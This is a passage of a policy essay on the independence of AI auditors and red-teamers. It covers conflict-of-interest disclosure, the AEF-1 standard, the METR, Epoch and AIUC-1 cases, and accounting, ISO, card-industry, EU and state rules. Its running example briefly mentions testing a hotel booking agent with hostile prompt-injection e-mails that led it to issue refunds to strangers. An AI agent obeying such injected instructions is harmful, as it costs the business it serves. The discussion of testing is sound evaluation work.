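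The statement should also describe the auditor's access, including who ran the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several governments' institutes. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. Someone who saw only the list of participants might assume that Kenya had checked the results itself.

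Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. The researchers count free credits from a provider as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. An auditor that relies on such credits should therefore disclose who can withdraw them, as well as what they are worth.

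Finally, readers need to know who saw the draft, what those people could remove, and what the audit left out. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper based on a survey of 25 earlier works on AI evaluation, proposes a template for reporting an audit's background and design choices, and the reasons for them. An auditor can put this information in an existing report instead of writing a separate document.

Auditors can legitimately keep some information secret. According to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, its Canadian counterpart argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods but would let evaluators withhold details such as hazardous datasets and ways of defeating a model's safeguards. That exception does not justify hiding an auditor's ties, because disclosing that a tester owns shares, for example, would not help anyone build a weapon.

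### What AEF-1 forbids and what it leaves to disclosure

AEF-1, the Forum's standard, comes with a checklist for evaluators to complete. Transluce's *Governance* page dates AEF-1 to 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and SecureBio helped develop the standard, so evaluators wrote the rules they now apply to themselves. They know better than most how a developer can constrain an evaluation, but they also had a reason to avoid rules they would struggle to meet.

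Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", so an evaluator under such control cannot honestly claim to have met the standard. A fee does not automatically amount to control, at least as SecureBio applies the rule. SecureBio accepts money for its costs but refuses any funding that depends on its results.

Section 2.4 is much less strict. It requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Its more specific points include whether a competitor owns a stake in the evaluator and whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor. As the section is worded, an evaluator could use a tester on the developer's payroll and still comply by disclosing it, unless the arrangement gave the developer control.

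Adan and colleagues summarise AEF-1's minimum conditions for access. Evaluators must be able to send the system any queries they like, and ideally should see its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat their tests, and enough time to be thorough. In the hotel example, a chat window that accepts any message might meet the minimum for queries, even if the testers never saw the agent's logs.

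The standard also gives the evaluator autonomy over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. A strict reading would rule out many commercial security audits. The software company told the testers not to test attachments, and a firm that accepted this limit would have trouble claiming it chose its own scope.

The table separates conditions an evaluator must meet from ties it may keep if it discloses them. The rows on contingent pay and redaction follow SecureBio's account of how it applies the standard.

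| Subject | Rule | Is disclosure enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Control by the developer | No organisational or financial control | No |
| Contingent pay | No funding that depends on the results | No |
| A competitor's stake in the evaluator | Disclose it | Yes |
| Staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Disclose it | Yes |
| Access, computing power and time | Enough for a thorough evaluation | No |
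| Scope, methods and presentation | The evaluator decides | No |
| Redaction | Only for sensitive information, and the evaluator says whether it affects the conclusions | No |

In practice, disclosure is also a fallback when the minimum conditions are not met. When SecureBio considers its access insufficient, it says so in its public report and explains how this probably affected its judgement of the risk. This is sensible because a limited test with a warning is often more useful than no test.

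AEF-1 covers one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues point out that it presupposes an evaluator that already has access, and they are more interested in whether evaluators can get access on their own terms and keep it. An evaluator could complete the whole checklist this year and be unable to repeat the test next year because the developer had stopped giving it credits.

### METR's disclosures about Anthropic

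METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, illustrates some of these practices. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR also disclosed Anthropic's redactions at the top of the report, whereas many auditors would have put that disclosure in an appendix.

Because Anthropic paid no fee, METR's donors in effect paid for the assessment, which took more than six person-months of work.

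FAR.AI, another non-profit that works with developers of advanced models, charges for its services, whereas METR gives up income to avoid one form of influence. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI explains that it charges to avoid subsidising private companies, and that it gives discounts to non-profits and public bodies. Its fees keep charitable money from paying for work that a rich company could afford. Both policies are defensible, and readers need to know which one applied.

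Evaluators also publish standing policies. SecureBio has a general policy on conflicts of interest, and Transluce links to its independence policy from its website's menu. Readers can use these policies to check whether an organisation does what it promised. Each report still needs its own statement, because a standing policy doesn't show who worked on a particular report or what those people owned at the time.

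SecureBio's policy does not let developers redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings, whereas Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's assessment. A reader who knew only that both organisations "allow redactions" would miss this large difference.

### Job offers, old jobs, relatives and donors

After Bak-Coleman's first article criticising the Forum, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. On 3 December 2026 he published a second article that looks for gaps in it. He invents a character, Andy, who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation. Their father, whom they have asked to invest in the AI company, funds the new organisation through his charity. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, plus equity to match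 what he gave up. Andy also fears losing future invitations if his report is harsh.

According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts. But the general condition in section 2.4 covers any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, and an honest Andy would have to disclose nearly all of them under it. The disagreement is over whether evaluators can be trusted to recognise their own conflicts when nobody asks about them directly.

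One of Bak-Coleman's real examples is an evaluator on METR's November assessment who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was true because the evaluator did not yet work at Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR evidently disclosed the talks itself. The example is good evidence that the question is too narrow, but it does not suggest that METR hid anything.

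Disclosure is not enough when the company being assessed offers an evaluator a job. Anthropic was about to go public, and an evaluator who expected to join might have had a lot to gain from staying on good terms with the company. The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to stop work on the assessment when the job talks begin. If the work is nearly finished, a colleague can recheck the evaluator's judgements, and the report can describe what the colleague changed.

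Luke Hewitt's past consulting is another example. He advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, which describes the model's risks and tests. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. A former paid adviser on a model has a tie to its developer, even if, as here, the subjects differ and he is not directly evaluating his own work. AEF-1's question about simultaneous work does not cover a contract that has ended.

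Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, which credits him in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The report assessed OpenAI among other companies, but Bak-Coleman found no mention of Cunningham's earlier job there in the report's AEF-1 checklist. The Forum's own letter cites this report and Transluce's mental health evaluation as early examples of AEF-1 in use, so both are work the Forum chose to represent the standard.

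Former employees who audit their old company may be too lenient with former colleagues, or too harsh if they left unhappy. They may also be the best people for the job, since they know where the company's problems are. Barring them would shrink an already small field. Disclosing their former role and leaving date takes one line and lets readers judge the risk of bias for themselves.

Scientific journals have long had rules for disclosing competing interests. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. The same window for METR's report would reach back to May 2022, so it would cover both Cunningham's job and Hewitt's work on the GPT-4o system card, which OpenAI published in August 2024. The disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has a 36-month window for most ties and no time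 limit for support of the work itself. It lists categories such as consulting fees and shares, so authors don't have to decide for themselves whether these count.

A disclosure period that includes only past work would not clearly cover job talks, so an evaluation checklist needs to include future work too. One question would cover all three real cases: has anyone on the team worked for the developer or a competitor in the past four years, or discussed doing so in future?

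The interests of relatives and donors are harder to disclose, because the evaluator may not know about them and publishing them raises privacy concerns. Andy knows that his sister owns the shares he gave her, but most people don't know what their siblings own. A sister who never agreed to be part of an audit may also object to having her finances published. A reasonable rule would require evaluators to disclose the interests they know their close relatives hold. The report could mention "a close relative with a substantial shareholding" without naming anyone.

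An evaluator can't inspect a billionaire donor's investments, but it can ask any donor who provides more than, say, a tenth of its budget to declare large stakes in AI companies. If the donor refuses, the evaluator can disclose that.

Andy's fear of losing future invitations is different because almost every evaluator of unreleased models shares it. If every report contains the same sentence about possible loss of access, readers will soon skip it. They would learn more if evaluators stated who decides whether to renew their access, when that decision is made, and whether the developer has ever refused them.

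Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages while the medical editors' policy takes about one. The comparison is a little unfair, since AEF-1 also covers access and methods. But he is right that a few questions borrowed from the journals would strengthen its section on conflicts of interest, and they would add little length.

### What experiments show

The case for disclosure assumes that readers who know about a conflict of interest will discount the advice by roughly the right amount, and that the adviser won't change the advice because of the disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both assumptions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

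In one experiment, volunteers guessed the value of jars of coins. They saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, so they relied on an adviser who could study it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, and only some of the volunteers they advised knew this.

Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16 on average, and the people they advised guessed about $14. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about the conflict and about $24 when the guesser did, so disclosure made the advice worse. Guessers who knew about the conflict were more sceptical, and guessed about $6 below the advice instead of about $3 below it. This wasn't enough to offset the higher advice, and their average guess rose from about $17 to $18.

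The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount their advice, or because they feel that a fair warning gives them moral permission to put their own interests first. The second explanation could plausibly apply to auditors. A security firm that has disclosed on the first page that the client paid for the report may feel less need to argue with the client's engineers over a rating of "moderate".

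The coin game leaves out much of what restrains an auditor. The advisers had no reputation to protect and no professional rules to follow, and nobody would repeat their measurements. They also could not remove the conflict of interest, because the researchers had assigned it.

In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with the listener's interests. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn the incentive down. Voluntary disclosure had a similar effect, because advisers wanted to be able to say they had no conflict.

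Together, the two papers suggest that disclosure works best for ties the auditor can still avoid. A tester who will have to report job talks can postpone them, and one who will have to report shares can sell them. Disclosure will not undo Cunningham's years at OpenAI or make Accenture give up its business with Claude. A disclosure rule may do little to change the auditor's behaviour in such cases, so the buyer should also look for recusal or an outside check.

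Discounting is also harder for a reader of an audit than for someone guessing at coins. Suppose 30% of agents on the market are unsafe, and every security firm passes 95% of the safe ones. An independent firm wrongly passes 10% of the unsafe agents, and a firm with a conflict of interest wrongly passes 30%. An agent that passes then has about a 4% chance of being unsafe if the independent firm audited it, and about a 12% chance if the other firm did.

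Disclosure is more useful as a reason to take precautions than as a way to calculate how far to discount the auditor's verdict. The hotel chain can learn from a disclosure which firm it is dealing with, but not how often that firm passes unsafe agents, which nobody has measured for AI auditors. The chain therefore can't calculate the 12%, but it can, for example, pay a second firm to resend the hostile e-mails or require a person to approve every refund above $200.

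### FrontierMath and the cost of late disclosure

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing AI models, and readers rely on its makers much as they rely on auditors. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems, of which existing models solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%.

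Around the same day, six weeks after the release, Epoch disclosed in a revision of its paper that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that the institute had made a mistake. He said its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors sooner.

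Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set to check the results. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but that model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December and probably used less computing power.

The funding was also defensible, because hard problems cost money and few other buyers wanted them. The late disclosure caused the damage. Mathematicians who might have refused to work for OpenAI, or asked for a higher fee, never got the chance to do so. Readers had treated the benchmark as a neutral test for six weeks, and they learned about the funding just as OpenAI announced a record score. Many suspected the worst, and the explanation sounded like an excuse, though it would have seemed routine in November.

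Epoch AI's *Our Funding* page now says that the organization "partnered with OpenAI" to create a mathematics benchmark, and that it receives money from large AI companies such as Google, although most of its funding comes from grants and donations. Auditors should be wary of using the word "partnered" in their own statements, since it doesn't show who paid whom.

According to Besiroglu, Epoch could not disclose the tie on time because it had signed away the right. An auditor should therefore settle the wording of its disclosure before signing the contract, and turn down a client who insists on keeping the relationship secret from people who will rely on the work.

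### A statement for a free audit

The short disclosure suggested earlier for the security firm's free audit covers only the exchange of testing for publicity. A fuller version could fit on half a page:

> The firm tested version 3.2 of the booking agent for 12 days in April 2026, free of charge. It normally charges $40,000 for this work. In return, the software company agreed before testing began that the firm may publish a case study 90 days after the final report, whatever the result. The firm receives nothing else from the company and does no other business with it. One tester worked for the software company until June 2024 and took no part in rating the flaws. Nobody else on the team has worked for the company or its direct competitors in the past four years, or discussed a job with them. No member of the team owns shares in these companies or knows of a close relative who does. The testers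 attacked the agent through chat and e-mail, but the company excluded attachments. It let the testers read the agent's hidden instructions but not its logs. The company read a draft of the report and could remove only confidential details. It removed the agent's maximum refund, which does not change the findings. It also asked the firm to lower one rating from critical to moderate, and the firm declined.

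The hotel chain can use the normal price to work out how much the software company saved, and the 12 days to judge whether the firm did a full job. The sentence on the former employee combines disclosure with recusal. A client is most likely to resist the last paragraph, because it reveals a disagreement. That paragraph also gives the hotel chain an obvious question to ask the software company's salespeople.

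Every sentence must be true on the day the firm delivers the report, so somebody should ask the testers about jobs and shares again at the end. If a tester started discussing a job with the software company in the second week, the firm would need to rewrite the second paragraph and have a colleague check that tester's work.

The statement belongs on the first page of the report and in the two-page summary. The contract should also require the software company to include the statement whenever it passes on any part of the report. Otherwise the firm could disclose its ties only to the software company, which already knows about them, and the hotel chain would not learn of them.

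## Professional standards and laws that require independence

Whether the security firm may do the free audit depends on its profession and on what it calls the report, even if it describes the audit honestly. In the version most likely to cause trouble, the firm tests the booking agent for free, the software company decides after reading the report whether to allow a case study, and the hotel chain then relies on the report. An accountant, a certifier and a payment-card assessor would each face different rules for this job. Most red-teamers would face only contract law and the FTC's rules on marketing.

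### Accountants and SOC 2 reports

In the United States, only a licensed firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) can issue a SOC 2 report on a service company's controls. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, written by a staff member of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), argues that CPAs are well placed to examine AI because their licences oblige them to be independent in fact and appearance. The AICPA has an interest in this argument because its members would sell the examinations. Still, CPAs can lose their licences for breaking the rules, a penalty that red-team start-ups usually don't face.

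The AICPA's code of conduct bans contingent fees when a firm audits or reviews a client's financial statements or provides a few related services. SOC 2 examinations are not among them, so a firm that does only a SOC 2 for a software company is subject instead to the AICPA's general independence rule. If the company can withhold a case study after a bad report, the firm has a financial interest in issuing a clean report, and a reasonable and informed outsider would probably object. The international accountants' code bans contingent fees for all assurance work.

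Most of the objection disappears if the software company agrees in advance to a case study whatever the result. Accountants may charge as little as they like, though the international code treats a fee too small to pay for proper work as a threat to competence. Joint marketing is riskier because, under the AICPA's code, a firm loses its independence if it has a material arrangement to combine its services with a client's product and market the package under both names. A joint launch that sells the agent and the firm's monitoring service together would probably count as such an arrangement, while a case study about a finished job would not.

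The hotel chain would learn very little about these ties from a SOC 2 report. The accountant's opinion describes the firm as independent but doesn't give the fee or list the firm's other work for the client. Readers have to trust the profession to enforce its own rules. State boards can suspend or revoke a licence, the AICPA can expel a member, and another accounting firm reviews the firm's work every three years. Some SOC 2 work has been poor despite these checks.

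Independence rules also leave the audited company with much control over what the accountant examines. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, an auditing software company, told the Journal of Accountancy that a vendor must first identify its own AI risks and decide what it wants to guard against, which later helps determine the criteria. She calls this "scope negotiation". An independent accountant could therefore examine who may change the booking agent's settings and never look at hostile e-mails.

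The AICPA is revising the criteria for SOC 2 and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026). The criteria determine what the accountant tests, while the independence rules are in a separate code of conduct, so new criteria would not settle the question of free audits.

### Auditors of listed companies

The strictest American rules protect investors in listed companies. They come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees these companies' auditors. An audit firm cannot provide any service or product to a listed audit client for a contingent fee, even one unrelated to the accounts. It also cannot have a direct business relationship with the client, except as its professional adviser or an ordinary customer.

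Congress also barred these firms from selling their audit clients several other services, including bookkeeping, financial information system design, and internal audit. The partners in charge must rotate off after five years. If someone from the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief, the firm generally cannot audit that client for a year. The client's audit committee, made up of independent directors, hires the auditor and approves its other work in advance. Every year the client must publish what it paid the firm, split into audit fees, audit-related fees, tax fees, and all other fees.

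The free audit in exchange for a case study would violate these standards for several reasons, and so would some existing AI arrangements. An accounting firm could not audit Anthropic's accounts if it had a joint business group with Anthropic that sold Claude, yet Accenture has such a group and evaluates Anthropic's models. Investors in listed companies are therefore far better protected from financial auditors' conflicts of interest than the public is from those of AI safety evaluators.

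The penalties are also much heavier. The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine a firm millions of dollars or bar it from auditing listed companies. The SEC can reject a company's accounts if the auditor wasn't independent, and the company must then pay for a new audit. This gives the company its own reason to check what ties the auditor has to it.

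These independence rules don't apply to a red-team test just because the software company is publicly listed. The PCAOB's *SECPS 1000.08 Appendices*, a set of older membership rules, define an SEC client by the audit of its financial statements. A firm that only tests the AI booking agent isn't covered, but one that also audits the company's accounts has to follow the rules for both jobs.

### Certifiers and the bodies that accredit them

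ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the international standard for firms that certify management systems, such as a company's arrangements for information security or AI. Accredia (2019), Italy's accreditation body, quotes the standard's definition of impartiality as the "presence of objectivity". A certifier meets the definition if it has no conflicts of interest or has resolved them so that they do not harm its work. Certifiers can therefore keep some ties. They could not avoid all of them, because their income comes from the clients they certify. The standard describes this source of income as a potential threat to impartiality.

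A certifier cannot advise a client on its management system and then certify that system. If it has carried out a client's internal audits, it must wait at least two years before certifying that client. The people who did the audit cannot decide whether to issue the certificate. In the hotel example, a colleague who had no part in the testing, and ideally none in the marketing, would make the final decision.

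ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not specifically prohibit free audits. However, it lists marketing among the relationships that can threaten impartiality, and it requires a certifier to examine its sources of income and show that commercial and financial pressures do not compromise its impartiality. A certifier paid only if the client liked the result would find that very hard to show. The certifier Normec describes a stricter practice in its *Principles of impartiality and objectivity*. It calculates the length and price of every audit under a given standard from the same matrix, so a salesperson can't waive the fee for a famous client or cut the testing days for a poor one.

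A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, covering conflicts of interest, financing and the AI knowledge that auditors need. The certificate they issue, under ISO/IEC 42001, concerns how a company manages AI. The software company could earn it by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and acting on incidents, even if the booking agent still gave refunds to strangers.

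Accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and Accredia in Italy, enforce the standards on the certifiers they accredit. They examine a certifier's staff, procedures and finances, watch some of its audits, and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. According to Sensiba, a Californian accounting firm, ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO 42001 in September 2024, and Sensiba received its own the following May. The ISO standards cannot stop an unaccredited firm from selling certificates, so buyers have to look for the accreditation body's mark and check that it covers the right standard. Certifiers have to publish their policy on impartiality, but the mark does not come with a list of their ties to the client, which would be more informative.

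### Payment-card assessors and penetration testers

Companies that handle card payments must meet a security standard from the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, which the card brands founded. The Council approves the firms that assess larger merchants. These firms cannot assess a company they control or have invested in. They also cannot offer customers gifts, services or other inducements to get assessment work, except compensation in an arm's-length deal.

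This comes closer than any of the accountants' rules to covering free audits. A free assessment in return for a public case study looks like an inducement, though a firm could argue that the exchange is an ordinary deal between two unrelated companies. That argument is weaker when the client can refuse the case study after seeing the result.

The disclosure rule is also more useful to readers than the accountants' one. The assessor must describe in its report the other services it provides to the client, including any of its own security products that the client uses, and what it did to prevent a conflict. If it recommends one of its own products as a fix, it must also mention alternatives. A security vendor that found prompt injection in the booking agent and sold a filter against it would have to disclose both facts in its report. The Council reviews samples of assessors' work, publicly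 lists firms whose work needs to improve, and can remove them from the programme. These rules and the Council's oversight apply only to assessments under the card standards.

CREST is an international non-profit membership body for penetration testers. It examines a firm's testing methods, staff vetting and handling of client data before admitting it, and members sign a code of conduct. A successful complaint can lead to a firm's expulsion. Membership is voluntary, although some public bodies and financial regulators require it for sensitive tests. Like most professional codes, CREST's mainly covers the duties a tester owes its client, such as competence, confidentiality and openness about conflicts. Disclosure to the software company, which is the client, would not tell the hotel chain that the audit was free.

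A large firm can be subject to several of these regimes at once. A-LIGN's *Impartiality, Inquiries, and Audit Methodology* lists the independence requirements of the AICPA, the card Council, three ISO standards and FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. A-LIGN goes beyond most of them by refusing to audit clients for which it has done other work. A three-person red-team start-up might offer the same hotel chain a report on the same agent without being bound by any of these requirements.

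### Why most AI red-teaming has no accreditor

Accreditation requires a written standard to check firms against and buyers who care about the result, and AI red-teaming has little of either. The nearest existing standard is probably ISO/IEC 17025, which requires testing laboratories to validate their methods and estimate the uncertainty of their measurements. The security firm could do this for part of the hotel job by reporting a range for the success rate of each of its forty hostile e-mails. It could not easily validate its skill at inventing a new e-mail that works better than those forty, which is what clients most want from a red team.

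The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Accrediting a laboratory to run a poor test would give the test credibility without improving it.

FedRAMP suggests that accreditation can cover security testing when a large enough buyer insists on it. Cloud companies that wanted to sell to federal agencies had to hire accredited assessors, whose work includes penetration tests. This gave assessors a reason to pay for accreditation and made it worthwhile to write detailed requirements. No comparable buyer has insisted on accredited testing for AI agents, though a group of large hotel chains could in principle.

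Firms can also stay outside the rules by changing what they call their work. Supkis Cheek explained that "assurance" is often a regulated term, so her company calls its document an "evaluation report". Her company knows the rules and is being cautious, but a firm that wanted to avoid them could use the same term. "Red-team assessment" has no legal meaning, and a customer may well take it to mean an audit.

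### The European Union's rules for outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the public or society as a whole. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to test their models themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them too.

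The promise has two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call, and could not appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. This second exception is realistic because few such evaluators exist, but a company might also gain from it by setting terms that good evaluators refuse.

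Signatories to the Code also promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to their models after release. Free access is therefore an obligation rather than a gift, though a signatory doesn't necessarily owe it to any particular evaluator and can still choose whom to favour.

The European Commission's AI Office has begun to work out what "independent" means. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, the Office wants a system that scores evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It says evaluators should be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal in July, and some of their suggestions were about how to score financial and management independence. The Office says its current views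 may change.

Much will depend on how the Office combines the scores. An evaluator that gets nine out of ten for expertise and three for independence has the same average as one that gets six for each, even though the first may earn most of its income from the company it is evaluating. If the Office instead sets a minimum for each score, the first evaluator fails however good its testers are. A minimum for independence would be safer, because a company can make up for missing expertise by adding a second evaluator but is unlikely to end a tie that it wants to keep.

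The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) makes clear that these requirements concern evaluators that model providers hire. An evaluator that worked for a provider without charge, in return for a case study the provider could veto, would be hard to describe as free of financial influence. However, the AI Office cannot strike evaluators off a professional register. The provider faces the penalty, a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The software company in the hotel example would have no such duty, because it builds an agent on somebody else's model.

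### Illinois, California and New York

The law firm Morrison Foerster described Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. The audits start in 2028. The White House accord sets an earlier deadline for hiring an auditor but is not legally binding. The Illinois audits will create steady demand for auditors, which raises the value of repeat business, so the law's definition of an independent auditor matters more than the number of audits.

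California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, do not require outside audits. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 also requires them to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved before a new model's release. But it sets no standard of independence for those evaluators, so a developer can comply by naming one that tested the model for free, sells the developer's products and hopes for a job there.

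The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1405* (2025) was an attempt to fill this gap. As amended on 3 April 2025, it would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out any audit that another state law required an independent third party to perform. The agency would publish each auditor's qualifications, a description of at most 200 words, and its standard procedures, and members of the public could report misconduct. California does not generally require AI audits, so the bill alone would cover very few audits and would not cover the free test of the booking agent.

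For the audits it did cover, the bill would bar an auditor with any financial interest in the audited company other than "financial compensation for performing an audit". An earlier version allowed any financial interest "necessary for the performance of the audit", which a lawyer could have interpreted much more broadly. A right to publish a case study is valuable, but it isn't clearly financial compensation or an ordinary financial interest like a shareholding, so a court could decide either way on whether the bill prohibits it. The auditor would also need the client's written permission to disclose confidential information, so a client could stop most informative case studies by refusing.

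The bill's employment rules are stricter but carelessly worded. They would bar an auditor from taking a job with the audited company within 12 months of finishing an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. The bill includes an exception to California's ban on agreements that stop people from changing jobs. Usually only individuals take jobs, but the bill defines an auditor as a person, a partnership or a corporation. It is therefore unclear whether the rule would bind the tester who read the agent's logs or only the firm that enrolled. If hiring a firm counts as employing it, no firm could audit the same company two years in a row, so companies would have to rotate auditors.

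The California Legislature did not require the report to disclose the auditor's ties, and the auditor would give the report to the audited company, not to its customers. The text sets no fine of its own, and the agency would pass complaints to other state agencies for enforcement. However, auditors would have to keep their evidence for ten years and could not punish staff who reported violations, both useful protections against a falsified report.

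### AIUC-1 and the people who profit from it

There is no public scheme, but a private one, AIUC-1, is growing quickly. Schellman (2026) describes thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs the scheme, does the technical testing and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence and writes detailed reports. For the booking agent, AIUC might send the hostile e-mails, and Schellman might check who reviewed large refunds.

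In October 2026, the AICPA gave AIUC-1 a large boost by announcing that it would pair the scheme with SOC 2. The AICPA and AIUC call the result the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

Some of these roles are less independent than the label suggests. AIUC leads the AIUC-1 standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, authorises the auditors and also has an insurance business. In ISO's system, separate organisations usually write the standard, accredit the certifier and issue the certificate. Schellman calls itself the first "accredited" AIUC-1 auditor in the headline of its announcement and the first "authorized" one in the text. "Authorized" is more accurate, because AIUC gains when its auditors bring in more clients, whereas ANAB is an outside body with no stake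 in how many ISO 42001 certificates Schellman sells.

Accounting firms also profit, since they earn fees for the audits. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation for AIUC-1 in November, and clients of the AICPA's members have a new reason to buy a SOC 2. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* offers to help companies "assess, strengthen, and certify" their agents. Telling a client what it has failed to do is ordinary audit work, but if "strengthen" means designing the client's safeguards, the firm will later be checking its own design.

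Companies that pass can use the certification as a selling point. KPMG had one of its AI systems certified and joined the consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large companies that helps shape the standard. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". Expert users improve a standard, and the consortium's size makes it hard for any one member to weaken it. But a firm that helps shape the rules, holds a certificate under them and may later earn fees from the scheme has ties that readers should know about. KPMG's announcement also names other certified companies, including Harvey and Cursor. A certifier can advertise a client's certificate only if the client passes, so this publicity is a benefit contingent on the result, even when every client pays full price.

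Insurance, by contrast, may give certifiers a direct reason to find flaws. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that AIUC has raised $40 million for its model of a standard backed by insurance, and argues that "the premium becomes the audit". The idea is attractive because an insurer that certifies dangerous agents will have to pay for the damage, so it should want strict tests.

How well insurance-backed certification works depends on who pays the claims. Suppose a certifier earns $70,000 in fees and premiums from an unsafe agent that has a 5% chance of causing a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000, so a certifier that pays all claims should refuse to certify the agent. If another insurer covers 90% of the claims, the certifier's expected loss is only $10,000, and it gains $60,000 on average by passing the agent. The other insurer would eventually notice, but perhaps not for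 years. Exclusions have a similar effect, because a policy that doesn't cover prompt injection gives nobody a reason to test for it carefully. Neely's advice to ask who underwrites an agent and what they exclude is therefore good, but a buyer should also ask what share of each claim the certifier pays.

### Registers, cooling-off periods and limits on other work

Reformers have borrowed most of their proposals from these older professions. A conflict register would publicly list each auditor's financial and professional ties, and the auditor would update it as those ties change. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before the work begins and to document how they manage any conflicts. Early disclosure lets the client or a regulator choose someone else.

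The EU already has a similar register for the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The regulation on EUR-Lex provides for a public call for experts and selection on objective criteria. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members cannot be employed by or have a contract with a model provider during their two-year term, and that their declarations of interest are public. The panel has at most 60 members, so the register is easy to maintain. A register for auditors would need more frequent updates, since a firm can win a new client mid-audit. AB 1405 would have the state publish each auditor's 200-word description of itself, but a list of the auditor's ties to AI companies would be more useful and hardly any longer.

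A cooling-off period is a compulsory gap between auditing a company and working for it, or the reverse. It usually lasts one year under the SEC's rules and AB 1405, and two years for a certifier that has done a client's internal audits. AI companies hire for urgent needs, and few would hold a post open for 12 months as a reward for a lenient report, so a year is probably long enough to stop a tester from hoping for a well-paid job. But honest testers also lose a year of the best opportunities in their field, and some would choose not to become auditors. A fair scheme might pay testers more, or apply only to the people who rated the findings.

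Limits on non-audit work address the income a firm earns from an audit client for other services. PwC UK (2025) sells AI assurance alongside advice on AI risks and controls, and describes the new assurance service as "distinct from" the advice. Separate teams help reduce the risks of familiarity and self-review, but the same partners receive fees from both teams. A-LIGN refuses to do both audit and other work for the same client, which is easier for an outsider to check than a separation between teams. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would extend the limit beyond the audited company, since it covers other business with "frontier AI companies", in the plural.

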